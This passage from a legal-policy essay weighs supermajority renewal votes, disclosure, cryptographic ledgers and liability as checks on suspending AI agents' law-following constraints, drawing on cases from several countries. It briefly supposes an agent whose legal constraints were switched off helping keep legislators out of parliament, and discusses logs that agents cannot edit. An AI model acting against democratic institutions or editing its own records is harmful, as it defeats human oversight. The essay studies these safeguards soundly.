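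They also predicted that declarations of emergency would become an empty routine. Once the label existed, a politician would struggle to tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that their deaths did not qualify as an emergency. They added that even six months was a long time, because if a six-month emergency followed an attack every five years, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

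Ackerman thought legislators would take the renewal votes seriously because they would have to face the people they had hurt. Detainees would come home angry after 45 days and tell their representatives. This argument is good for detention but poor for secret operations by AI agents, because legislators could renew the suspension without hearing from anyone it had harmed.

They also cited research by the law professor Cass Sunstein, who found that juries can move toward more extreme positions as members talk. They suggested that a large majority might sweep doubters along and that a high threshold might not slow it down. Ackerman replied that jurors are beginners who deliberate in a closed room, while politicians hear competing demands every day. He added that if supermajority rules made opinion more extreme, Americans should also worry about the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto.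 His argument was stronger, although neither side tested the claim on legislatures.

Tribe and Gudridge were more persuasive about the kind of power a government needs. Much of the work that prevents attacks is dull and continuous, such as translating and comparing information. They wrote that it calls for "narrow but constant power", whereas Ackerman offered broad power for a short time. Ackerman accepted that surveillance was a hard case and suggested deleting the data after the emergency, which he called a partial solution at best. Removing known malware from routers is also continuous work, so a permanent statute with narrow warrants suits it better than a series of emergencies. Renewal by growing supermajorities would then be reserved for the rarer suspensions that no warrant could cover.

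Cole doubted that Congress would act as a check at all, because it usually rallies round the president and had ignored its existing duty to review emergencies every six months. Ackerman replied that under existing law an emergency continues if Congress does nothing, whereas under his statute it would lapse, so the president would be the one demanding a vote.

Cole also argued that different powers need different time limits, while Ackerman wanted a single vote on the whole package, so that voters could see who was responsible and agencies could not quietly keep their favourite powers. But Britain let its power to exclude terrorism suspects lapse in 1998 while renewing related powers, which a single vote would have made harder. A legislature could get both benefits by holding one vote on whether the suspension continues and allowing separate votes only to remove powers from it.

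Cole's last objection was that a president who already has broader powers under other laws will never ask for an emergency with strict limits. Ackerman agreed and said the new statute must repeal or cut back those laws.

### South Africa's unused escalator

Under section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60% of the members. No extension may exceed three months. Ackerman called this provision the first supermajority escalator in constitutional law.

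Because the rule has only two steps, it would not have constrained the government at the time. The African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats after the 1999 election, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. The rule would constrain a government more now, because the party won only 159 seats in 2024 and had to form a coalition. With its largest partner, the Democratic Alliance, it has 246 seats, or 61.5%, so a few rebels could block a second extension unless smaller parties made up the difference.

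When the coronavirus arrived in 2020, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The statute lets a minister extend the declaration a month at a time, and ministers did so until April 2022 with no vote in the Assembly. The restrictions included a strict national lockdown and a ban on selling alcohol. Section 37's growing supermajorities limited none of this, because the government had another power that was easier to use.

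A suspension law for AI agents could fail in the same way. If an agency could relabel an operation as maintenance, or buy the same service from a contractor whose agents the law didn't cover, its director would never need to seek a 60% vote.

### When one party has the votes

In March 2022, after gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days, the Legislative Assembly suspended several constitutional rights for thirty days. It has renewed the suspension roughly every month since. By March 2025 it had passed 36 extensions, and the police had arrested more than 85,000 people.

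El Salvador's constitution requires a three-quarters vote of the deputies to lengthen the time that police can hold a suspect before a judge sees the case. President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies had the votes, and the first decree passed with 67 of the 84 deputies in favour, one short of 80%. An escalator like Ackerman's might have stopped the emergency at the fourth vote, which would have required 80%, if no other deputy had joined the 67.

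Bukele's party could also have met Ackerman's rising thresholds by changing the election rules. In June 2023, during the emergency, El Salvador's Assembly cut itself to 60 seats. At the next election the party won about 70% of the vote and 54 of the seats, or 90%, enough to pass every threshold without an ally. Ackerman wanted to bar officials from using emergency powers to change the basic laws on the legislature, but that would not have stopped this change, which the Assembly made by ordinary legislation. Poland's constitution has a broader rule that forbids any change to the election laws during a state of emergency. A supermajority rule needs that protection because a government that controls the election rules can raise its own share of the seats.

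The vote counts alone do not show that the Assembly was wrong to renew the emergency. Murders fell steeply while it was in force, according to government figures, and Salvadorans re-elected Bukele with more than 80% of the vote. But the requirement of growing supermajorities is meant to protect people whom a popular government has stopped caring about, and it cannot do that against a coalition this large. Those people would need courts to protect them, and the Assembly had dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021.

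Hungary is a milder example. In March 2020, Viktor Orbán's government needed four-fifths of the votes to rush a pandemic law through parliament, and the opposition refused. The four-fifths requirement delayed the law by only a week. The government then passed it under normal procedure, which needed two-thirds, and gained the power to rule by decree with no end date.

### Who has to win the vote

A threshold can also be too high if it applies to the people trying to stop an emergency. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Soldiers entered the Assembly building, and some members climbed the fence to get in. At about one in the morning, the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The constitution obliges the president to comply when a majority of all 300 members demands it,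 and Yoon did so about three and a half hours later.

If South Korea's constitution had required a two-thirds vote to end martial law, the members would have been ten votes short. An escalator, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, would not have helped on its own either, because Ackerman's timetable gives a president a week before any vote. His separate rule that an emergency must follow an actual attack would have made Yoon's declaration unlawful. A legislature that adopts an escalator should therefore keep the right to end a suspension at any time by simple majority.

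The members also needed time to reach the chamber. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the vote to lift martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A law-following AI agent would refuse to keep legislators out of parliament. If an official had switched off its disposition to follow the law, it would probably have acted faster than the soldiers did to keep them out.

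### The American law that works in reverse

By the 1970s the United States had four declared emergencies still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. One of them, declared over the Korean War, had become the legal basis for the trade embargo on Cuba. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to control such declarations. During the debates the House rejected an amendment that would have required a vote of Congress for an emergency to last more than thirty days.

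The Act instead let the president declare an emergency alone. The emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress could end it earlier by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed the second check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. The House had used a similar power to overrule an official's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law through both chambers and sending it to the president, who may veto it. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to comply with the ruling. Presidents can now veto resolutions that would end their own emergencies, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

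The Act reverses Ackerman's design. At his highest step, 21 of 100 senators can end an emergency, whereas under the Act, 34 senators can keep one going even if the other 66 and the whole House oppose it. The president can renew it without a vote by notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the official register.

The Act's duty to review also has no force. The Act says each chamber of Congress "shall meet" every six months to consider ending an emergency. Ackerman found that neither chamber had ever done so by 2004 and courts offered no remedy. In 1987 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, read the rule as only giving members a chance to force a vote.

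In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The vote was 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override him, and the emergency lasted until his successor ended it in January 2021. If the president had needed a simple majority in Congress to continue the emergency, those votes would have ended it within weeks. That requirement was the important reform for this case, and raising the threshold to 60% for later renewals would have added nothing because the emergency would already have ended.

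Congress ended the coronavirus emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution. By 2025 around fifty emergencies were in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Most are the legal basis for economic sanctions. Many would probably survive a vote, but Congress has voted on few of them.

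House leaders have also found a way to avoid the votes that members can force. In March 2025 they passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's new emergencies over trade with Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadline for a vote never arrived.

### What a blocking minority could demand

High thresholds give power to a minority, which may use it badly during a real emergency. If 82 of 100 senators believe a suspension should continue and renewal needs a simple majority, at least 32 of them would have to defect for it to fail. If renewal needs 80 votes, any three of them can threaten to block it unless they get a new bridge for their state or a promise about an unrelated bill. The 18 opponents who sincerely think the emergency is over cannot block renewal on their own.

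Ackerman gave little attention to bargaining of this kind, but he recognized that limiting emergency powers too strictly can backfire. Poland allows only one extension, of sixty days, even if the danger continues. He thought this invited officials to break the law when the danger was still real. His own plan carries some of the same risk. A president who needs 80 votes out of 100 and gets 75 can say that a small minority is sabotaging the nation's defence, and much of the public may agree. Ackerman relied on the courts to act if the president continued the emergency anyway, because the vote count would make the breach obvious.

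The design also assumes that the minority wants the constitutional order to survive. After the German election of July 1932, the Nazi party held 230 of the 608 seats in the Reichstag, nearly twice the number it would have needed to block an 80% vote. A party that hopes to profit from chaos could end the government's emergency powers when they were most useful.

The danger of a blocking minority depends on what the government can still do after a failed vote. If a suspension ends while malware is still spreading, the agency can ask a judge for warrants, send human staff, or propose a narrower statute that needs only an ordinary majority. A wrongful block would then slow the response somewhat. If the government had replaced most of its staff with agents and had no other lawful way to act, the minority could demand almost anything in return for its votes. Legislators can reduce that danger by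 keeping warrants, human staff and ordinary legislation available, and by capping the threshold at two-thirds, which a government could reach in a real crisis without making concessions to win the last few votes.

### Whether later legislatures must obey

Most legislatures would put an escalating vote threshold in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can usually repeal. If a suspension needed 80% of the vote and got 75%, the same 75% could immediately repeal the threshold and pass the suspension under the old rules.

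Britain came close to this in October 2019. A 2011 Act required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, 434 votes, for an early election called by motion. The government's motion got 299. The next day the government introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the Act and needed only a simple majority. Some opposition parties had already said they would support an election on the right date, so the main opposition party could no longer block one and decided to support it too. The bill passed by 438 votes to 20.

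The American position is less settled, because the Constitution does not specify whether Congress may add supermajority rules to the few it lists. Tribe and Gudridge noted that the escalator raised a constitutional question. Ackerman had himself fought a House rule that required a 60% vote to raise taxes, on the ground that one majority should not bind the next. He defended his escalator as an exception, arguing that the Constitution treats taxation as a routine power but allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, only in cases of rebellion or invasion. In his view, a higher threshold helps Congress keep to that limit.

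That argument covers detention and does not obviously apply to AI agents. A law that lets agents enter routers suspends a criminal statute, which Congress may amend at any time. A court could accept Ackerman's exception for habeas corpus and still decide that a supermajority rule for computer-access law was an ordinary attempt to bind future majorities.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who are sceptical about legal limits on presidents, have argued that Congress may even protect a supermajority rule from repeal by simple majority. Ackerman found this implausible and accepted that a majority could repeal his statute, but he hoped that it would hesitate. Legislators who would readily vote for another two months of emergency might not want to publicly destroy a safeguard that an earlier Congress had adopted in calmer times. In his reply to the critics he was less hopeful and conceded that a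 panicked majority might repeal the statute or pass "supplementary" legislation to get round it.

A constitution can protect the threshold more firmly, but only from coalitions too small to amend the constitution. South Africa's 60% rule is in its bill of rights, which takes two-thirds of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces to change, so a government with 59% cannot remove it on its own. An 80% rule in a constitution that two-thirds could amend would not bind a coalition of 70%. El Salvador's constitution gave little protection in July 2025, when 57 of the 60 deputies amended it to let presidents seek re-election without limit.

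If a majority repeals an escalator, Ackerman wanted judges to treat the repeal as a warning. A court might defer to a suspension passed under the agreed rules, but examine much more closely one that passed only after its supporters had abolished them. For the router owners, that closer examination could matter more than the loss of the supermajority requirement, if a court has jurisdiction and someone knows enough to bring the case.

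## Disclosure and review after the fact

The router owners cannot challenge an entry they never hear about, so review after the fact starts with disclosure. Governments have five main tools for it.

| Tool | What it needs | What it can impose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to the people affected | A record of who they are, and a date when secrecy ends | Nothing directly, but recipients can complain or sue |
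| Published statistics | Complete counts from every agency, made in the same way | Political pressure |
| An inspector's report | Access to the agency's files and staff | Recommendations, and referrals to prosecutors |
| A public inquiry | Power to summon witnesses and documents | Findings and recommendations |
| A court ruling | A claimant, evidence and a legal standard | Orders to stop, destroy data or pay, or a declaration that the government broke the law |

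Notice is the most useful safeguard for the people affected. Under American wiretap law, the people named in an order must normally receive notice within ninety days of the order's end. The notice must include the order's dates and whether officers recorded anything. In foreign intelligence surveillance, the government must notify people only if it intends to use the results against them in a legal proceeding. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not challenge Section 702 because they could not show that the government had collected their own messages. The government had told the justices that criminal defendants would receive notice and could bring the challenge instead. But prosecutors had not been giving that notice, and they first gave it eight months after the ruling.

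Britain partly solves this problem by letting anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that it happened. The tribunal checks the agencies' files itself and can cancel a warrant, order officials to destroy records and award compensation. This would suit the router owners well, but they would still need a reason to be suspicious.

Published totals can show the public, without identifying anyone, that suspensions doubled in a year. A company that overrides its own agents' constraints could publish the same kind of count. But a total cannot show whether a particular order was justified. An inspector can find that out by comparing the order with the files behind it, as in the review of the Carter Page applications. However, inspectors depend on the government for their access and their jobs. When five inspectors general reviewed President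 Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, John Ashcroft and several other former officials declined to be interviewed, and the inspectors could not compel them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had acted unlawfully, but did not reinstate them.

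### Records, access and repair

All five tools depend on someone having kept a record. In November 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of the interrogation of prisoners held in secret. A special prosecutor investigated the destruction and brought no charges over it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reconstructed much of the interrogation programme from more than six million pages of cables, emails and other documents, which it could do only because the CIA had made and kept those records.

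Review also comes too late for some kinds of harm. A bank can unfreeze an account in a day, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. An agent can restore a router's old settings if it saved a copy, but it cannot undo having read a private file. A suspension order that relies on later review should therefore require agents to save a copy of anything before they change it. It should also exclude acts that a later ruling could not put right, because those need prior approval.

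### Canada's nine days

Canada offers the best recent test of these tools, because its emergency law prompted an inquiry and several court cases, and they reached opposite conclusions. Parliament passed the law in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which had given the cabinet very broad powers. The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* sets a series of deadlines:

- The government must show Parliament each emergency order within two sitting days. Secret orders go to a committee of both houses, sworn to secrecy, which has thirty days to cancel or amend them.
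- Within seven sitting days of declaring an emergency, the government must give its reasons and ask both houses to confirm the declaration. If either votes no, the emergency ends that day.
- Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can force a vote on ending the emergency at any time.
- A public order emergency, the kind declared in 2022, expires after thirty days unless the government continues it and Parliament agrees.
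- The committee must report at least every sixty days while the emergency lasts.
- Within sixty days of its end, the government must set up an inquiry, whose report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end.

Nobody had used the Act before the "Freedom Convoy" reached Ottawa on 28 January 2022. Protesters against coronavirus rules blocked the city centre with hundreds of vehicles, and others blockaded border crossings. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), Ottawa's police chief warned on 2 February that there might be no policing solution. By 14 February police had cleared three border crossings in Ontario under ordinary law. That day they arrested eleven people near the crossing at Coutts, Alberta, and seized a cache of weapons. About 500 vehicles were still in central Ottawa.

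The government declared a public order emergency the same day. Its orders banned certain assemblies and required banks to freeze, without a warrant, the accounts of people involved in them. The federal police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. Police cleared the streets of Ottawa between 17 and 21 February. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, by 185 votes to 151 according to Courthouse Libraries BC. The government revoked it on 23 February, before the Senate voted.

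No court ruled during those nine days. Kristen Nagle, a nurse who had joined the protest, filed a challenge on 17 February and asked the Federal Court to halt the measures. The Red Deer Advocate's *Judge nixes doomed bid to halt emergency orders* reports that Judge Richard Mosley heard her request on 25 February, two days after the measures had ended, and dismissed it as moot. A fourteen-day router operation could easily finish before its first hearing too.

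### The inquiry and the courts disagree

The government appointed another judge, Paul Rouleau, to run the inquiry. He heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers, and on 17 February 2023 he reported that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Act. He did not consider the factual basis for this conclusion overwhelming, and he accepted that reasonable and informed people could disagree.

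Mosley turned out to be one of those people. The Attorney General of Canada's *AGC Factum on Motion to Strike* (2022) tried to stop the remaining court challenges, arguing that revocation had made them moot and that all but two of the applicants lacked standing to sue. Mosley agreed that the dispute was no longer live but heard it anyway, reasoning that a later government could otherwise take similar measures without guidance from the courts. If courts always dismissed moot challenges, a government could also avoid every ruling by ending each emergency before the hearing.

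In *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada*, Mosley (2024) declared that the decision to use the Act was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. He also found that the ban on assemblies infringed freedom of expression and that the order to the banks infringed the right against unreasonable searches.

The inquiry had supplied some of the most damaging evidence. The Act borrows its definition of a security threat from the law governing Canada's intelligence service, and the service's director had told Rouleau that the service never concluded that the protests met that definition. He had nevertheless advised the prime minister to use the Act. The head of the federal police had written on the eve of the declaration that police had not yet exhausted their existing tools, but she never got to present that view at the ministers' crisis meeting. Two civil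 liberties groups asked Mosley to admit this material, and he did so over the government's objection.

Two experienced judges knew much the same facts and disagreed, partly because they had different jobs. Rouleau was examining the whole episode and recommending improvements, while Mosley had to decide whether the government had stayed within the statute. But both considered whether ministers had reasonable grounds, so their different jobs do not fully explain the disagreement. The remaining conflict is over how far a reviewer should trust a cabinet that had to decide quickly. National's *Hindsight 2022* quotes Mosley admitting that he might have agreed with the ministers had he been in their position.

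In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. It wrote that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security" (quoted in Global News, *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*, 2026). The court's summary of the judgment, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), also describes the bank order's implementation as "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". The government replied that both courts had judged it with hindsight. That is a fair complaint about anything that came to light after 14 February, but the police view and the intelligence service's assessment already existed on that date. The harder problem is that ministers may be blamed for missing something their own officials had failed to pass on.

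The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines up to 10 May 2027 but no hearing date. A final ruling on the nine days of emergency power will therefore come more than five years after they ended.

### What the disagreement changed

The account holders gained little from the ruling. Mosley granted declarations, not damages, almost two years after their accounts had been reopened. A declaration can help someone who later sues for compensation, but each person has to bring that claim. The ministers faced no penalty. In *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, Eyre, a former provincial minister who supports the challengers, concedes that nobody responsible will go to jail or face other sanctions, and complains that no one has formally accounted for what happened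 to the people whose names went to financial firms. Parliament has not changed the Act in response. The text current to June 2026 was last amended in June 2023, before either ruling.

The ruling has a larger effect on future governments. Unless the Supreme Court reverses it, a cabinet that wants to use the Act will need evidence that fits the statutory definition and a reason why existing law is not enough. Lawyers also now know that a court may rule on an emergency after it has ended. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) contrasts the judgment with common law courts' long habit of deferring to the executive in emergencies. Posner and Vermeule's prediction that judges defer in a crisis may still hold, because both courts ruled after the danger had passed. Distance from the emergency is an advantage of later review, but the delay denies victims a prompt remedy.

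The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) cites Rouleau's conclusion from the inquiry to support the government's request that the Supreme Court hear the appeal. The inquiry's documents and testimony helped the other side more. A legislature that sets up an inquiry into the suspension of AI agents' legal constraints should make sure that courts can use the inquiry's evidence, whatever its chair concludes.

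### Forgiveness by statute

If review finds that an official broke the law, a legislature can still ratify the act. British parliaments have long done this through acts of indemnity, which protect people from legal consequences for past acts. In September 1766, after a bad harvest, ministers banned wheat exports by royal proclamation while Parliament was not sitting, although a statute still allowed the trade. Lord Camden, who had rejected the argument from state necessity in *Entick v Carrington*, defended the ban as forty days' tyranny at most. Parliament then passed an act protecting those who had carried out the ban.

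The Indemnity Act 1920 was far broader, barring most lawsuits over officials' good-faith acts during the First World War for the country's defence or the public interest. It still let people whose property the government had taken claim compensation, but victims cannot count on Parliament to preserve such claims. In 1964 Britain's highest court held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The following year Parliament retroactively cancelled the right to payment.

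After newspapers exposed President Bush's surveillance programme, customers brought about forty lawsuits against telephone companies for helping the National Security Agency without court orders. In 2008, the act that created Section 702 gave the companies immunity by requiring judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions was met. For the president's programme, the condition was that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been found lawful. A judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

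Supporters of immunity argued that a company asked for urgent help cannot investigate a secret programme and should be able to rely on a written assurance. They also feared that companies would otherwise refuse lawful requests in the next emergency. These concerns are serious, but customers were supposed to be able to sue the government instead. Those suits largely failed, and because the companies were immune too, nobody paid damages. In the one case where a judge awarded damages for the warrantless surveillance, $20,400 to each of two lawyers, an appeals court reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had not waived the government's immunity.

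The 2008 act also ordered the inspectors general to conduct the review that led to the 2009 report. Congress had in effect replaced the lawsuits with a review that revealed many facts but could not compensate anyone.

### When officials expect to be forgiven

Critics of ratification object that once people expect forgiveness, the law no longer deters them. History gives this objection some support. From the 1720s until 1828, Parliament passed indemnity acts almost every year for office-holders who had not taken the Anglican sacrament as the law required, which let many Protestant dissenters hold office despite a law meant to keep them out. The result was humane in that case, but it also shows how a rule weakens when people can count on a pardon. Qwest, a large American telephone company, refused the government's requests for call records because it thought them unlawful, according to its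 former chief executive's lawyer. An executive who expected immunity would have had less reason to refuse.

Gross's model relies on uncertainty about forgiveness to make officials hesitate. Yet some prospect of forgiveness is useful, because an official who is sure of punishment has a strong reason to hide what happened. Suppose an official who authorised an illegal suspension has a 30% chance of being caught if she conceals it, and will go to prison if it comes to light and Parliament doesn't forgive her. If Parliament may forgive only officials who come forward, she does better to disclose whenever she thinks the chance of refusal is below 30%. But suppose Parliament forgives 80% of officials whether or not they came forward. Disclosure then carries a 20% risk of prison, while concealment carries only a 6% risk (20% of the 30% chance of being caught), so she does better to conceal it.

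On this reasoning, a legislature should never promise indemnity in advance, should refuse it for concealed suspensions, and should wait until the facts are public before deciding whether to grant it. When Congress excused companies in 2008 for their part in the programme, much of it was still secret, so many members could not know what they were excusing. Victims should still receive compensation even when the official goes unpunished.

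Canada's Act instead settles liability in advance. Ministers and officials who act in good faith under it are not personally liable for damages, while the state remains liable and must offer reasonable compensation for losses. This protects victims better than the American arrangement did, but it leaves ministers with little to fear beyond bad press or losing an election.

### Proving facts about a secret order

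Agencies often have good reason to delay disclosure, since hackers who learn of a clean-up can move their malware. American judges seal surveillance orders for a similar reason. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts often forgot to unseal them, so temporary secrecy became permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, giving basic facts such as the type of crime and the length of the seal. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) develops his proposal with cryptography.

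Their system starts with a public ledger, a record to which participants can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. When a judge signs a secret order, she posts a *commitment* to it, which works like a sealed envelope. In their implementation, a computer joins the text of the order, m, to a random string, ω, and runs both through a standard function called SHA-256:

c = SHA-256(m, ω)

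The output c is 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly recover the order from c, and the judge cannot later produce a different order that gives the same c. Without the random string, a hacker could guess the order by running likely orders through the function and looking for a match.

A *zero-knowledge argument* then lets someone prove a fact about the contents of the envelope without opening it. An agency can prove, for example, that the email address in its request to a company is the one the judge approved. If publishing that link would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the address matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without identifying which. This would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest, because the companies would have found no matching entry from a judge.

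To allow totals to be published without revealing individual figures, each judge splits her figure into random pieces and sends each piece to a different office. Suppose one judge has approved seven suspensions and another five, and there are three offices. Only the last three digits of a sum count. The first judge sends out 412, 873 and 722, which add up to 2,007, or 7. The second sends 350, 118 and 537, which add up to 1,005, or 5. The offices add the pieces they receive and get 762, 991 and 1,259. These add up to 3,012, or 12, which is the correct total, and no office has learned either judge's figure. Frankle and colleagues proposed twelve pieces, one for each of twelve federal appeals courts, which would keep each figure secret as long as one court remained uncompromised. Their version added up figures for 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded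 a threshold took much longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests.

### One suspension order, step by step

Frankle and colleagues designed the system for requests to technology companies, but it can be adapted to the router operation:

1. A judge signs an order that lets the agency's agents delete one piece of malware from 4,000 listed routers within fourteen days. She posts a commitment to the order, a commitment to each router's serial number, and the date when the seal expires, 180 days later.
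2. Each time the agency sends an agent into a router, it posts a commitment to that serial number and an argument that the number is on the judge's list. The public can check this without learning which router it is.
3. Twice a year, the courts publish totals: how many suspension orders they approved, how many routers those orders covered and how many orders ran longer than thirty days.
4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and its random string. Anyone can run them through SHA-256 and confirm that she has not changed the text. The agency sends notice to the owners. If the judge publishes nothing, the overdue date is visible on the ledger and anyone can demand the order.

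The computing time is manageable. In the tests, the slowest arguments took about two minutes to make and a third of a second to check. At that speed, one computer would need about five and a half days to make 4,000 of them and 23 minutes to check them all. The largest test compared one item with 1,000 others, so the judge might have to divide her list into four. These were laboratory tests, and they don't show whether an intelligence agency would agree to use the method.

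### What the cryptography cannot prove

The ledger cannot reveal an order that nobody entered on it, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match events. They rely partly on incentives. A company that receives a request can see whether the agency recorded it properly, and has reason to report a missing entry to avoid looking complicit. If the agency and the company collude, a judge may still ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors bring the evidence to trial. The router operation has neither protection, because the agent accesses the router directly, without a request to a company, and an agency that only deletes malware may never need to go to trial.

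A proof that a request matches an order does not show that the order was justified. If the agency invented the threat in its application, every later step could still pass the check. The same is true if an agent enters the right router and does something the log omits. The system also assumes that courts follow the procedure honestly. It further assumes that whoever sets up the system destroys some secret random data, because anyone who kept that data could forge proofs of false statements.

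*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier proposal by Goldwasser and Park, deals with cases in which the legal ruling itself is secret. An agency could prove that it had followed the ruling without publishing the ruling. This might reassure someone who trusts the court, but it would trouble Dyzenhaus, because people cannot argue against a rule they are not allowed to read. A legislature could allow temporary secrecy about targets while requiring immediate publication of the legal grounds.

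Later researchers have tried to make logging harder to avoid. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, designed encryption that officials can open only after activating a warrant, which leaves public evidence. The equivalent for AI agents would be an override that does not work until the order is recorded on the ledger. It would help against an agency that forgets or cheats, but not against one that secretly runs an agent with the override already built in.

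### Logs of what an agent did

With human staff, a reviewer has to reconstruct events from emails, memories and whatever notes people chose to keep. An AI agent acts through a computer, so the system that runs it can record every instruction it receives, every file it opens and every command it sends. In the Canadian case, it took an inquiry to establish that the police chief's view had not reached the ministers' meeting. A log of what an agent told its principal, and when, could settle that kind of question quickly.

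Reviewers could also rerun an agent's decision, which is impossible with a human official. If the agency keeps a copy of the exact version of the agent it used, an inspector can give that copy the same information and instructions again. She can then change one detail, such as which political party a router's owner supports, and see whether the agent behaves differently. She would need to run the test many times, because an agent may not respond the same way each time. This could expose the biased tax audits that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine.

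The log has to be outside the control of both the agent and its principal, since either might have a reason to edit it. A separate body could hold it, with a commitment to each day's entries posted on the public ledger so that later changes would be detectable. The log should record actions directly and not rely on the agent's account of its reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong. A full record of everything an agent saw inside 4,000 home routers would also be a valuable surveillance file, so inspectors should be able to search it under rules, but the agency should not.

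Agents could also produce millions of log entries in a fortnight, more than an inspector's staff could read. The staff could instead check a random sample and every entry that an automatic filter flags, such as one showing access to a device not on the list.

### Liability for the person who signs

Penalties don't deter an AI agent, so even a perfect record of its actions deters nobody unless the law makes the person who signed the suspension order liable. American law does not reliably do this. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a man detained after the September 11 attacks sued the attorney general and the FBI director over his treatment. The Supreme Court held that senior officials are liable only for their own unconstitutional conduct, not for that of their subordinates. If a human officer illegally breaks into a router, the owner may at least have a claim against that officer, but if an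 AI agent does it, the agency's director can argue that he did not break in himself.

A statute could close this gap by treating the signatory as having personally done everything the order permits. Responsibility for what an agent does beyond its order is harder to assign. If the order clearly limited the agents to 4,000 routers and a defect caused one agent to enter a router outside that group, the developer looks more responsible than the official. If the order was vague, or the official ignored a warning that the agents had exceeded earlier limits, the official should answer for the excess. In either case, the state should compensate the router's owner and recover the money from whoever was at fault, so that the owner does not have to prove who was at fault before being paid.

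Personal liability for every loss would be unworkable, because one order could cause more damage than any official could repay. It might also deter officials from signing orders needed in a real emergency. The law could instead reserve personal penalties (a fine, loss of office or prosecution, for example) for serious fault, such as lying to the approving judge, hiding an order, or keeping agents at work after it expired. An official who disclosed everything and relied on independent approval would have a defence. This would keep the protection that Canada gives to good faith, but officials would have to show what they did to qualify for it.

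The statute should require the signature of a specified senior official who lacks immunity. If the president signs, immunity may make the penalty unenforceable, and if a junior employee signs, superiors can let that person take the punishment and continue as before. Any superior who orders the signature should also be liable, as far as immunity allows. A president could still pardon the signatory for a federal crime, but could not cancel the router owners' claims for damages. The deadline for suing should run from the day the owners receive notice, because otherwise an agency could keep an order sealed until it was too late to sue.

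## Exceptions already written into AI rules

Several AI rules let someone grant an exception when the normal procedure would be too slow or get in the way of urgent work. Five examples, two European and three American, release people from a duty, for example police officers who want to scan faces in a crowd or officials who want to use a system before testing is finished. None of the five lets anyone switch off an AI agent's own refusal to break the law.

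The exceptions already written into AI rules are the nearest precedents for conditions on suspending AI agents' legal constraints, because their drafters had to decide who could grant an exception, how long it would last and who would be told. Waiving a duty that applies to people can also weaken an agent's constraints indirectly. O'Keefe and colleagues want every agent tested for law-following before it enters a sensitive government role. An official who can waive that testing could put an untested agent into such a role without ordering it to break a law.

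### Live face recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans the police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. This usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, which each member state may choose to permit. They cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, the prevention of terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes.

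*Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, reproduced by RGPD, sets out a further procedure for countries that permit these uses. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified case of urgency, the police may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits urgency to cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first.

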